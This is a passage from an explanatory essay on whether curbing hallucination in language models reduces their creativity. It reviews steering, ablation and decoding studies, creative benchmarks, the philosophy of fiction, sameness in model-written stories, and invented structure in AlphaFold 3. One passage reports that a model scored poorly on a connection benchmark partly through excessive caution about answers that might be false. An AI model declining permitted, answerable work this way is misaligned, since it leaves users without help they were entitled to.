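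This is good evidence that some components support both creative writing and wrong answers. It is weaker evidence about creativity as a whole, because Glazer and colleagues highlight only the components, out of ten, that beat the random control. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, since if each component had a 5% chance of beating the control, an average of only half a component in ten would do so. The components that affected stories but made no unusual difference to factual answers matter just as much, because they suggest that part of the creative process is separate from what produces wrong answers.

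Glazer and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction from premise 2, starting with components that help creativity and then checking accuracy. Premise 2 concerns an engineer who starts with accuracy and wants to know whether creativity must suffer. If removing a component improved factual answers and left stories unchanged, that component would be a counterexample, but a search that begins with creativity would miss it.

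Some of the gain in accuracy may not come from reduced hallucination, because an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. When asked in which decade of the 17th century the New Model Army was created, Qwen answered "1645" before the ablation and "1640s" afterwards. Only the second answer was marked correct, although 1645 is the right year. In another example, the answer changed from "clothing" to "skirt". The new answers fit the questions better, but the old ones were not false.

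### Steering toward and away from creativity

Glazer and colleagues also used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction as it writes. For 50 sets of three words, they had each model write one story from a prompt that demanded originality and one from a prompt that asked for a straightforward story. They averaged the residual stream over each group of stories and subtracted the plain average from the creative one. The difference, v, is the creativity direction. They then added a multiple of it at every word the model generated:

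h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one layer, and α sets the strength of the push, which is toward creativity when α is positive and away from it when α is negative. This α is unrelated to the weight in Mohsin and colleagues' trade-off.

| Model | α | Correct answers on TriviaQA | Surprise in stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 |
| Llama | 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 |
| Llama | +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 |
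| Qwen | −2 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| Qwen | 0 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| Qwen | +2 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

At these extremes, the two scores move in opposite directions in both models. Steering away from creativity improved accuracy, so the damage that any interference would cause can't fully explain the effect.

At the settings in between, accuracy and creativity look less like a fixed trade-off, because a model can lose one without gaining in the other. At α = 1, Qwen's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 37.5%, and its surprise score was 0.078, slightly lower than without steering. At α = −1.5, Llama's surprise score dropped from 0.051 to 0.036, while its accuracy stayed at 50.2%.

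Surprise is also a narrow measure, since a story made of unrelated sentences would score well. Glazer and colleagues cite earlier work in which the score correlated well with experts' judgments of creativity, but that correlation may not hold for stories written under steering. They did get similar results on other tests, where steering toward creativity raised Llama's score on the Alternative Uses Test from 19.3 to 28.6 and Qwen's on the Divergent Association Task from 68.1 to 73.7, although Llama's score on the second test did not improve.

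Their last experiment compared each model's creativity direction with its hallucination direction. To find the hallucination direction, they gave each model 500 TriviaQA questions and subtracted its average activations for correct answers from those for wrong ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The two directions had a similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama.

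As a control, Glazer and colleagues used a direction for positive or negative sentiment, taken from film reviews. In Llama, its similarity was −0.07 to the creativity direction and −0.13 to the hallucination direction, so it was nearly unrelated to both. In Qwen, the figures were −0.46 and −0.39, which makes the control imperfect because both directions are somewhat related to sentiment. But sentiment explains little of the similarity between the two Qwen directions, since subtracting the sentiment component from both would still leave a similarity of about 0.69 between them.

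Uncertainty could be another shared factor. A model's wrong answers come largely from questions it doesn't know the answer to, and a prompt that rules out the obvious story also leaves more possibilities open. That would fit premise 1, but the shared direction would then be a sign of uncertainty rather than of creativity in particular.

Even if the direction were completely shared, not every user would have to accept the trade-off. Glazer and colleagues measured creativity in stories and accuracy in quiz answers, and an operator can change α between requests. The trade-off is unavoidable only when one response must be both original and accurate, as in a research proposal or a historical novel.

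Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) found a similar link by changing models' weights, the numbers fixed by training. In *CreativityNeuro*, they identified weights that were important for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise", then increased those weights in six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models did better on the Divergent Association Task, and 720 human raters found their suggestions for using objects more original and surprising, but less useful.

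The same change reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues then tried to protect factual ability by leaving unchanged any weights that were also important for exam questions. This halved the number of weights they changed, yet accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They conclude that the two abilities are entangled, but acknowledge that the result may come from how they measured a weight's importance. An earlier team had used the same measure to improve models' mathematics without lowering MMLU scores. However, MMLU tests reasoning as well as recall, and choosing a wrong answer from four options is only loosely related to inventing a fact.

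### Methods designed to reduce hallucination

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that other researchers had developed to reduce false answers.

In Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. If a draft biography says that a scientist was born in Vienna, one question might be where she was born. The model uses no outside information, so the method can correct the draft only if the model is more accurate when answering the separate question than when writing the biography.

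Decoding by Contrasting Layers, or DoLa, changes the probabilities of words. A program can read a provisional prediction from an early layer of the network as well as the final prediction from the last one. DoLa finds the early layer that differs most from the last and favors words that became more likely in between:

score(w) = log q_final(w) − log q_early(w)

Here q is the probability that a layer gives to word w. DoLa considers only words with at least a tenth of the final layer's highest probability. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. An early layer gives Sydney 50% and Canberra 10%, and the final layer gives them 45% and 40%. Ordinary sampling would slightly favor Sydney, but DoLa strongly favors Canberra because its probability quadrupled between the two layers while Sydney's fell.

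For retrieval-augmented generation, Banerjee and colleagues added to each programming problem the three best-matching passages from a collection of tutorials, documentation and code.

They tested the methods on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One benchmark, NeoCoder, has 199 competitive programming problems, each with up to five banned techniques. Its divergent score is the share of techniques in a program that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. In the other benchmark, CS4, the divergent score measures how rarely a story repeats a sequence of two, three or four words. The table shows the changes compared with the same models without any of the methods.

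| Method | Change in divergent score, programs | Change in divergent score, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3%, mostly below zero | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | No test |

The 12.5% gain came from the smallest model, and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters gained only 2% to 4% on programs. DoLa's effect on programs was 1% or less in three of the five models. Convergent creativity, which for programs meant passing every test without using a forbidden technique, hardly changed with any method.

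Banerjee and colleagues expected all three methods to suppress creativity, so they were surprised that Chain of Verification increased it. But they did not measure whether hallucination fell, so the methods may have prevented many errors on these tasks or none. This matters most for retrieval, where they suspect that the passages were often irrelevant because the programming problems were written as short stories and the retrieved documents were technical. If the passages didn't improve accuracy, their small effect on creativity isn't evidence for or against a trade-off.

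The creativity scores have faults too. NeoCoder's divergent score counts unusual techniques even if the program doesn't work, and a story can score well by avoiding repeated phrases without containing an original idea. Chain of Verification also gives the model more steps in which to come up with ideas, so an ordinary model allowed to write several drafts might improve just as much. Banerjee and colleagues did not test this.

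Banerjee and colleagues also investigated why DoLa reduced creativity. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether it was about to produce a divergent program. Probes on the early layers predicted this best, and DoLa subtracts the influence of those layers. When the researchers amplified the five layers most closely associated with creativity and suppressed the five least associated, divergent scores rose and convergent scores did not fall.

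For programs, they increased originality without reducing correctness. This seems to conflict with Glazer and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off is "a structural property" of these models. The two teams may have been studying different things, since writing a program that passes its tests is a different task from remembering who hosted a World Cup. Glazer and colleagues' examples of corrected answers also come from components in the middle layers, roughly the 10th to the 17th, rather than the early ones. "Creativity" in these experiments may be several processes, only some of which contribute to false answers.

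### Ideas and errors in the same answers

A direct test of premise 2 would measure originality and error in the same answers. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) came close. They gave six models 100 open-ended problems in ten scientific fields and collected ten short answers to each. Other models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for originality, value and feasibility, and people checked the classifications.

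Yang and colleagues call an answer a "defective hallucination" if it contains factual errors, contradicts itself or violates scientific principles. They call it an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. An answer can meet this second threshold without being false, so the category consists of strong ideas. The name is therefore misleading, but measuring strong ideas makes the data more useful, because the question is whether a model can produce more of them without making more errors.

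All six models produced more strong ideas and fewer defective answers with a relaxed prompt that encouraged innovation than with the standard prompt, which required strict adherence to facts. With the relaxed prompt, GPT-4o's strong ideas rose from 9.6% of answers to 18.6%, and its defective answers fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, strong ideas rose from 52.6% to 71.1% and defective answers fell from 1.2% to 0.3%.

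Other changes did produce a trade-off. Retrieval reduced both strong ideas and defective answers in all six models. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 did the same in the five models that allowed it, though the loss of ideas was often small. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, strong ideas fell from 13.4% to 12.4% and defective answers from 3.2% to 1.4%. Asking the models to think step by step reduced errors in all six, but strong ideas increased in one model, stayed level in another and fell slightly in four. Yang and colleagues conclude that the relationship is nonlinear and depends on several factors.

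Comparing the models also gives no sign of a trade-off. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-R1 had the most strong ideas and the fewest defective answers. The two models with the fewest strong ideas, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, had the most defective answers. A more capable model can apparently do better on both measures.

These results depend heavily on the judges, and the answers, at most 70 tokens long, were too short to contain many factual mistakes. The relaxed prompt also lowered feasibility scores in all six models, for example from 3.86 to 3.73 in GPT-4o. Schapiro and colleagues' raters likewise found the more original uses for objects less useful. Originality may therefore trade off more reliably against practicality than against truth.

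*CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests larger and more recent models on 931 questions. For each question, the model must give as many connections as possible between two things. One question is how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A possible answer is that Vettel and Max Verstappen both drove for Toro Rosso, and Verstappen is Piquet's partner. A chain of connections scores zero if any link is false. A true chain scores higher if its links are specific and if it differs from the model's other answers.

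The second condition matters because accurate answers can be dull. When asked to connect the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with members of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, GPT-5 produced 19 chains. Thirteen went through UCLA, where he studied, and the other six through the Presidential Medal of Freedom.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, had the highest scores. False chains earn nothing, so these models could not have won by inventing freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score, which Wadhwa and colleagues attribute partly to its reluctance to give answers that might be false. This is the clearest sign of premise 2 in a frontier model, because excessive caution kept it from offering connections that would have counted. Claude Opus 4.7 also did poorly, but Wadhwa and colleagues attribute its low score to the short time it spent reasoning.

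The benchmark probably scores the most original answers too low. In a check against human labels, the model used to judge factual accuracy identified 94% of the false links but also rejected 23% of the true ones. If those mistakes were independent, a chain of three true links would be accepted only about 46% of the time. Many of the mistakes involved obscure people and things, which inventive answers are more likely to mention.

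*CREATE* compares models that differ in many ways besides accuracy, so it can't show what would happen if a developer made one of them more accurate. Glazer and colleagues found shared components in Qwen and Llama but leave open whether larger models have them too.

### A law, a feature of current models or a result of the method

Experiments do not support the claim that reducing hallucination reduces creativity for every model and every method. Yang and colleagues got more good ideas and fewer errors from the same models by changing a prompt. The formal bounds on hallucination do not imply the claim either, since a model can decline to guess unknown birthdays without losing any story ideas.

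The evidence better supports the view that the link between hallucination and creativity is a feature of some current models. Two teams, using different techniques, found that pushing small models toward creativity made them less accurate on factual tests. The link is only partial, though, and its strength may differ in a model a hundred times larger.

The size and even the direction of the trade-off depend on the method. Lower temperature, DoLa and steering change the model's choice of words throughout a response, whether or not the word states a fact, and all three tended to reduce originality when set to favor accuracy. Chain of Verification revises a finished draft, and it usually made the result more varied. Retrieval led to fewer strong ideas in Yang and colleagues' tests but made little difference in Banerjee and colleagues'.

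Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim, though true of some common methods. Altman warned that a model allowed to say only what it is completely sure of would lose its "magic", and Gemini 3.1 Pro's result suggests he was right about that approach. His hope for a model that is creative or factual on demand also looks reasonable, because a prompt or a steering setting can already move a model some way in either direction. None of these experiments tested the hardest case, a long piece of work that has to be original and accurate throughout.

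## When invented content is acceptable in creative work

The best argument for premise 3, that invention is harmless in creative work, comes from the philosophy of fiction. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) compared a New York Times report with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a lieutenant named Andrew Chase-White potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. The reporter commits herself to the truth of what she asserts, has to be able to give evidence for it, and is insincere if she doesn't believe it. Murdoch uses the same grammar and ordinary meanings but takes on none of these commitments, so she has made no mistake if no such lieutenant ever lived.

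Searle argues that Murdoch pretends to make assertions without trying to deceive anyone, like somebody playing Nixon in charades. Writers and readers share conventions that suspend the usual link between statements and the world, which a liar relies on. Benioff's word "lies" therefore doesn't fit a made-up character, and neither does "hallucination", because the character isn't supposed to match anything real.

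Searle also argued that a text is fiction because of its author's intention, not its wording. This test is hard to apply to language models, since the same sampling produces a character's birthday and a false birthday for a real person, and it is doubtful that a model intends either. In practice, the person who asks for a story or publishes it as one can supply the intention. A paragraph from that story would become a false assertion if someone pasted it into an encyclopedia.

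### Mistakes in fiction

A novel also refers to real things. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking "what counts as a mistake". If Conan Doyle had Sherlock Holmes walk from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, he would have made a mistake, even though Holmes never existed. What counts as a mistake also depends on genre, since a science-fiction hero can cross space in a microsecond and Holmes can't. Some sentences in novels are plain assertions. Searle thinks Tolstoy meant the opening of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, as a claim about real families.

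A story can also contradict itself. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) lists several kinds of plot hole, including historical anachronisms, characters who act against their established motives, and contradictions of earlier facts in the story. *Lost in Stories* (2026) classifies the errors models make in long stories, including impossible timelines, shifting geography, and characters who forget their own abilities. These contradictions are a form of drift, and they can ruin a story even though they don't mislead anyone about the real world.

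### Whether false answers make better stories

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confabulation* that hallucination has positive value because false replies resemble stories more than true replies do. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a text is a story and applied it to three collections of conversations.

| Collection | Who wrote the false replies | Average score, false replies | Average score, true replies |
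|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The largest difference is in FaithDial, but people wrote those replies, so it is weak evidence about language models. In HaluEval the difference is only 0.017, and the most story-like quarter of true replies starts at a slightly higher score than the same quarter of hallucinated ones. More story-like replies also tended to be more coherent, but the relationship was extremely weak, with a pseudo-R² of 0.004. Sui and colleagues acknowledged that they did not test whether people benefit from such replies.

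*Critical Confabulation*, a follow-up by Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), tested whether models could help with work like Saidiya Hartman's. Hartman, a scholar, uses storytelling to reconstruct the lives of enslaved people whom archives barely mention, while keeping speculation distinct from fact. The researchers built timelines for 156 little-known people from a collection of Black writing, then hid one event at a time and asked models to supply it. They counted an answer as correct if its meaning was close enough to that of the hidden event.

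Most models scored below 50%, and the best, GPT-5-chat, scored 59.7%. Models were better at guessing a person's roles than their thoughts and opinions. Sui and colleagues conclude that prompts encouraging hallucination reliably help, but one such prompt, borrowed from HaluEval, lowered every model's score. Guesses also earn points for matching what the documents record, so a high score is evidence of good inference and doesn't show that false answers have value of their own.

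### Being creative and being wrong

Oliver Bown, who studies creative machines at the University of New South Wales, replied to Altman in an essay in The MIT Press Reader. He describes creative work as a search with no known solution. The search can be blind without being random, like a radar sweeping every direction in turn, but someone has to recognize a good result. In brainstorming, people hold back judgment at first so that ideas keep coming, and evaluate them later. Bown thinks that a language model can supply ideas and even critique them, but that the user has to make the final judgment because the model doesn't share the user's goals.

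A supermarket app suggested recipes based on what customers were buying. Its recipe for an "aromatic water mix" would have produced chlorine gas. Like any new recipe, it had no correct version to match, but it implied that the result was safe to consume, and a customer could have relied on that. Invented content can therefore be harmful even when there is no correct version for it to match.

Bown accepts that novelty can arise without anyone judging it, as it does in evolution and in accidental discoveries. He objects to treating error as the source of creativity, since people can imagine freely without mistaking what they imagine for fact.

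The standard definition of creativity in psychology, which requires both originality and effectiveness, supports him. In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco describe this definition as widely accepted and propose combining the two qualities in a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, this is the square root of originality times effectiveness. An idea that scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for effectiveness gets 0.3, where an ordinary average would give it 0.5. An idea with zero effectiveness scores zero for creativity, however original it is.

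In *GenAI-Assisted Fantasies* (Communications of the ACM), Berry Billingsley and Ted Selker propose that people stop calling invented outputs hallucinations and treat them as fantasies, which help users imagine implausible but intriguing worlds. In *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination*, also in Communications of the ACM, Selker distinguishes fantasies from confabulations, which fill the gaps between known facts with plausible material.

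When Billingsley and Selker asked ChatGPT for literature skeptical of geoengineering, it added a list of works that still needed to be written, including a feminist critique called "The Hubris of the Stratosphere". That title is a fantasy rather than a hallucination, because ChatGPT presented the work as unwritten. When Bown asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper, it added a subtitle that belonged to a different paper, which is a hallucination because Bown had asked about a real paper.

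Billingsley and Selker apply the word "fantasy" much more widely, though. One of their examples is an AI-generated likeness of a dead crime victim, which told a courtroom what had happened and what should happen next. Another is a £70 writing course from the BBC's commercial arm, taught by an AI version of Agatha Christie. The target in both cases is what a real person thought. A judge who takes the likeness's words as the victim's own views is using them as evidence, even if they are called fantasy. Billingsley and Selker do see a danger here, and recall the radio play of *War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners who did not yet know the conventions of radio drama. Selker adds that people tend to assume computers are factual.

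A third article, *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity* in Communications of the ACM, argues that the acceptable amount of hallucination should depend on the kind of request. It contrasts objective requests, such as listing capital cities, with subjective ones, such as "draw like Dürer". It counts a picture in some other style as a hallucination, but not an exact copy of a Dürer. Such a copy is completely unoriginal, so an output without hallucination is not necessarily creative.

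### How original model-written stories are

Invented content is not always original either. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four small models from different developers simple requests such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. Half of the stories contained a lighthouse, about a quarter had a character called Elias, and 88.3% used at least one word from a set of 11.

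"Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of recent novels. In the later training data of one model, OLMo 3, fewer than 4% of the stories contained any of the 11 words, so the models were not simply copying common stories. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters and toward a few safe stories, but they did not test this.

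More detailed prompts don't necessarily make models' stories more varied. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories written by people and by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in response to 44 Reddit prompts. An automated judge read one story and picked which of two others had the more similar narrative. When one of the two came from the same model as the first story, the judge picked it between 80% and 90% of the time for most models. When the first story and one of the others were both by people, the judge picked the human one only 30.8% of the time, so stories by people tended to resemble a model's story more than each other. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that the most advanced models write something close to an average story. Raising the temperature had little effect on models tuned to human preferences, and asking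 for a story as different as possible from earlier ones brought little improvement.

There is less evidence for the stronger claim that all models produce similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected metaphors about time from 25 models and found two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They point out that the original study collected no human answers, which might also have favored the river, and they found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

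Adding information to the prompt can make the texts much more varied. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that giving the model a different author's biography for each text reduced the average similarity between texts from 0.682 to 0.580. Within genres, the AI texts were on average more varied than the human ones, the opposite of Thennal and Hatzel's result. But the two studies used different measures, and one imitated prize-nominated fiction while the other used Reddit stories of 200 to 300 words.

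*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested where a person's contribution matters most. The study divided story writing into planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision, and assigned each stage to a person or an AI. Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones, but the AI stories were more alike. The stories became more varied when a person did only the planning or only the revising. They remained as creative as the all-AI stories when the person planned, but became less creative when the person revised.

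A single model-written story can seem original to someone who hasn't read the others, and its invented content is often good enough to use. But to a magazine editor who receives hundreds of these stories, a character who keeps reappearing, such as a lighthouse keeper, is a cliché.

### Five hard cases

Premise 3 is true only of details that nobody relies on, and most creative works also contain details that somebody does rely on. Searle's question about what would count as a mistake helps distinguish the two kinds of detail.

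A novelist writing about Naples in 1943 can invent a baker, his shop and everything he says. But it would be an error to show American soldiers patrolling the city in August, because the Allies only arrived on 1 October, unless readers know that the book is an alternate history. Attitudes are harder to check than dates. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares models' imitations of Victorians to costume drama, because they combine period language with present-day assumptions. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting alone did not produce convincing historical text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports progress since then, but none of the models it tested was fully persuasive about the period from 1831 to 1930. Reasoning models could usually recognize their own weak answers when shown them beside better ones, so a second check might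 catch some errors. Such errors mislead the novelist first, then readers who trust her research.

Viewers of a biographical film expect invented dialogue, since most private conversations were never recorded. They may also accept a character who combines several real colleagues. An invented crime is different, because the film is about a real person and many viewers will never read a biography that would correct the error. It could also hurt the person's family, even if they know it is false. Captions at the end about what happened to everyone have to be true, because they are presented as fact. Generated footage that imitates old newsreel is riskier than an acted scene, because viewers may take it for a record of the event.

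A family photograph is a record, not fiction, so invented details in a restored copy can mislead. Suppose a tear has destroyed part of a grandmother's face. Blau and Michaeli's work implies that software has to guess the missing part to produce a realistic face. A guess at the studio backdrop does little harm, but a wrong guess at her mouth shows the family a smile that isn't hers. An invented badge on a uniform could lead a genealogist to research the wrong regiment. Descendants who never met her are the most likely to be misled, so the family should keep a scan of the damaged original with the restored copy.

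An architect's rendering shows a building that does not exist yet. In an early sketch, a staircase nobody asked for may be an idea worth building. Once a developer uses the picture to sell apartments, it works more like a promise. The developer can still invent the people, furniture and clouds, but not windows missing from the plans or sunlight the site never gets. The street already exists, so leaving out the tower opposite is an error that could mislead buyers and the planning officials who judge how the building would fit in.

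A history game for children can include an invented messenger boy for the player to control, but it should be accurate about who won a battle, who was enslaved and which tools existed. Adults usually know that a novel mixes real and made-up people, but a child learning about the period for the first time may not be able to tell which characters are real. Underwood and colleagues have a similar worry about students who ask a model to speak for the past and can't tell whether the answer is a caricature.

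Pictures in the game need checking too. *Synthetic History* (2025) reports that one image generator, SD3, produced anachronistic clothing nearly ten times as often as another, SDXL, in tests. Even correct details can give false confidence. In an Iron Age simulation described in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026), an AI character mentioned the Atuatuci, a real tribe that Caesar wrote about. This made the simulated world more coherent, but it was not evidence that anything the character described had happened. If the game generates dialogue during play, teachers cannot check every line beforehand, and the generated world may drift over a long session. In a safer design, historians would write the events and the facts about real people, and the model would improvise only the messenger's conversations.

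## Invented detail in scientific evidence

Some invented detail is harmless even when scientists use a model's outputs as evidence. Premise 4, which says that invention is harmful in science, seems most plausible in these cases, because scientists then draw conclusions from details that the model may have made up. But a weather model can generate 50 versions of next Tuesday, of which at most one will come true, and forecasters are better off with all 50. In contrast, a shadow that software has added to a lung scan could send a healthy person to surgery. Rathkopf tries to explain this difference in work on generative models in science.

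### Which errors do damage

Rathkopf argues that whether an output is wrong depends on how someone interprets it. If a diffusion model generates a picture of a cat that never existed, anyone who takes it for a photograph of a particular animal is mistaken. But a researcher can generate 10,000 such pictures to train a cat detector without making that mistake. She needs the statistics to be right, such as how often the fur is striped, and they can be right even though every cat is invented.

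Scientific fields usually have a standard way of reading each kind of output. Chemists read a predicted structure as the positions of atoms in a real molecule, and radiologists read a scan as a picture of the patient. Rathkopf judges an output by whether it is accurate when read this way, whereas Aithal and colleagues compared outputs with the training distribution. The two tests can give different results. If software adds a typical tumor to the brain scan of a patient who has none, the scan fits the training distribution but is wrong about the patient.

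In his 2025 draft, Rathkopf called an error corrosive if it is substantive, non-strategic and resistant to anticipation. A substantive error would change a conclusion. A non-strategic error is an accident rather than a deliberate simplification. An error resists anticipation if users have no systematic way to tell where it is likely to occur.

A generated hand with six fingers misrepresents human anatomy, and nobody intended it. It is not corrosive, because people notice it at once and few scientific conclusions depend on it. It could become corrosive among images used to train software to recognize polydactyly (being born with extra fingers), because a sixth finger is what the researchers are looking for.

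The frictionless plane of physics textbooks is also false. On a 30-degree slope without friction, a sliding block accelerates at 4.9 meters per second squared. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, it accelerates at 3.2. Ignoring that difference could ruin a design, but physicists leave friction out on purpose and know how to add it back.

An invented lesion in a medical scan meets all three conditions. It could lead to a biopsy, nobody added it deliberately, and it looks real.

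The third condition is less clear-cut than the others, because users may know how often an error occurs without knowing where. Suppose a program adds a false lesion to 1% of scans of healthy people, and 1% of all patients have a real lesion, which the program always shows. Among 10,000 patients, the scans will show 100 real lesions and 99 false ones. A researcher who wants to know how common the disease is can correct for the false ones. But if a doctor sees a lesion on one patient's scan, the doctor knows only that it has about an even chance of being real.

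In a later revision of the paper, Rathkopf defines hallucination by three conditions. The output misrepresents its target under the standard reading, the misrepresentation is not strategic, and it comes from the model's own generation rather than from faulty training data or input. A hallucination need not mislead anyone, and Rathkopf compares a recognized one to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them.

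The revision places more emphasis on the workflow, which includes the model, the automatic checks, and the people who interpret the model's output. If a second scan shows that a phantom lesion isn't real, the lesion is still a hallucination, but the workflow has made it harmless.

Another philosopher, Ramón Alvarado, has argued that rigorous science requires knowledge of how and why a model fails, which is rarely available for a neural network. Rathkopf replies that scientists need only know the conditions in which errors occur, and enough about the subject to filter out the errors or attach a warning to them. He accepts that this may be impossible in a field where scientists know little. This is a serious limit, because a new source of evidence would be most useful in a poorly understood field.

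Rathkopf also considers the objection that the real safeguard is testing afterwards. A laboratory can determine a protein's structure, and anyone can wait two weeks and check a forecast. He answers that scientists had theoretical reasons to expect AlphaFold to be reliable before large-scale tests confirmed it. Later testing also doesn't help people who have to act first, such as officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

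### Invented structure in AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Most stretches of the chain fold into a stable shape, but intrinsically disordered regions keep changing shape in response to the molecules around them, so no single arrangement of atoms describes them. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, predicts the positions of atoms in proteins and in the DNA, RNA and small molecules that bind to them. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the model can invent plausible structure in disordered regions.

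AlphaFold 2 predicted a single best structure, in which disordered regions appeared as loose ribbons that users could recognize at a glance. AlphaFold 3 replaced the part that produced this structure with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from atomic coordinates. The model learns local chemistry, such as bond angles, from removing slight noise, and the overall arrangement of the atoms from removing heavy noise.

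Each predicted structure is one sample from a distribution, so its local geometry is sharp even where the predicted positions of the atoms are uncertain. In a disordered region of a protein, the result may be a compact fold that does not exist. Blau and Michaeli's tradeoff between realism and accuracy has the same consequence for black-and-white images, where a realistic guess for an uncertain pixel must be black or white rather than gray.

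AlphaFold 2's training included violation losses, which penalize chemically implausible structures and needed careful tuning. Abramson and colleagues trained AlphaFold 3 without this safeguard because the diffusion process already produced sharp local geometry and, in most cases, realistic chemistry.

In his 2025 draft, Rathkopf attributed the reliability of the AlphaFold workflow partly to theoretical constraints during training, which describes AlphaFold 2 better than AlphaFold 3. In the revision, he instead points to the theoretical rules that AlphaFold 3 uses to rank its finished candidates, which agrees with the original AlphaFold 3 paper.

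A generated molecular structure can look realistic and still be chemically wrong. Many molecules have a mirror image that they cannot be rotated to match, a property called chirality, and the two versions of a drug can have different effects. AlphaFold 3 receives a reference structure with the right chirality as part of its input, and the formula used to rank its predictions penalizes chirality errors. Abramson and colleagues still found such errors at a rate of 4.4% on PoseBusters, a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins. For one enzyme bound to a sugar acid, AlphaFold 3 produced the alpha form of the acid instead of the beta form, which differs from it at a single carbon atom.

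To reduce invented folds, AlphaFold 3's developers used cross-distillation, which means training one model partly on another's predictions. They added to the training data structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for proteins that bind to each other. These structures usually show disordered regions as long, extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to produce similar loops. The developers report that this greatly reduced hallucination but did not eliminate it.

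A fixed loop is also an inaccurate picture of a moving region, although disordered regions do tend to be more extended than folded ones. Its main advantage is that biologists know how to read it. It is rather like the frictionless plane, in that its inaccuracy is deliberate and specialists allow for it.

### What AlphaFold 3's confidence scores can catch

AlphaFold 3 also estimates its own errors. Training it to do this was difficult because diffusion training covers only one noise-removal step at a time and never produces a finished structure to check. The developers therefore added a short rollout during training that generates a complete structure in larger steps than usual. A program compares this structure with the experimental one, and a part of the network called the confidence head learns to predict the differences.

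One of its scores, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how accurately the model has predicted the structure around each atom. Abramson and colleagues color atoms below 50 orange and those above 90 blue. Another score, predicted aligned error, covers pairs of positions and estimates how far off one would be if the other were lined up with the true structure. Two parts of a protein can each have a high pLDDT while a high predicted aligned error between them indicates that their relative arrangement is a guess.

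In one example with several protein chains, the model assigned high confidence to two pairs of chains that it had placed well. It assigned its lowest confidence to two other pairs, whose predicted contacts were almost entirely wrong. Higher confidence also correlated with higher accuracy across a large set of recently published structures.

Invented folds in disordered regions typically receive very low confidence scores, so most of them won't mislead a biologist who checks the scores. If she sees a spiral colored orange for very low confidence, she knows not to trust it. But if she copies only the coordinates into another program, the spiral will look as reliable as the rest of the protein.

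The scores also help the system choose among candidates. By default, Abramson and colleagues ran the model from five random starting points, called seeds, and drew five structures from each. They ranked the 25 candidates by predicted accuracy, with a penalty for overlapping atoms and a bonus for structures that expose more of their surface to the surrounding liquid. The bonus counteracts the model's tendency to fold disordered regions too tightly.

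Rathkopf cites as evidence that the ranking works that it selected more accurate structures as the number of candidates grew. It clearly did so for antibodies bound to their targets, and accuracy was still improving at 1,000 seeds. Abramson and colleagues did not see a large improvement for most other kinds of molecule. The ranking may still work for those molecules, since choosing well makes little difference when the candidates are all alike, but the evidence is narrower than Rathkopf's summary implies.

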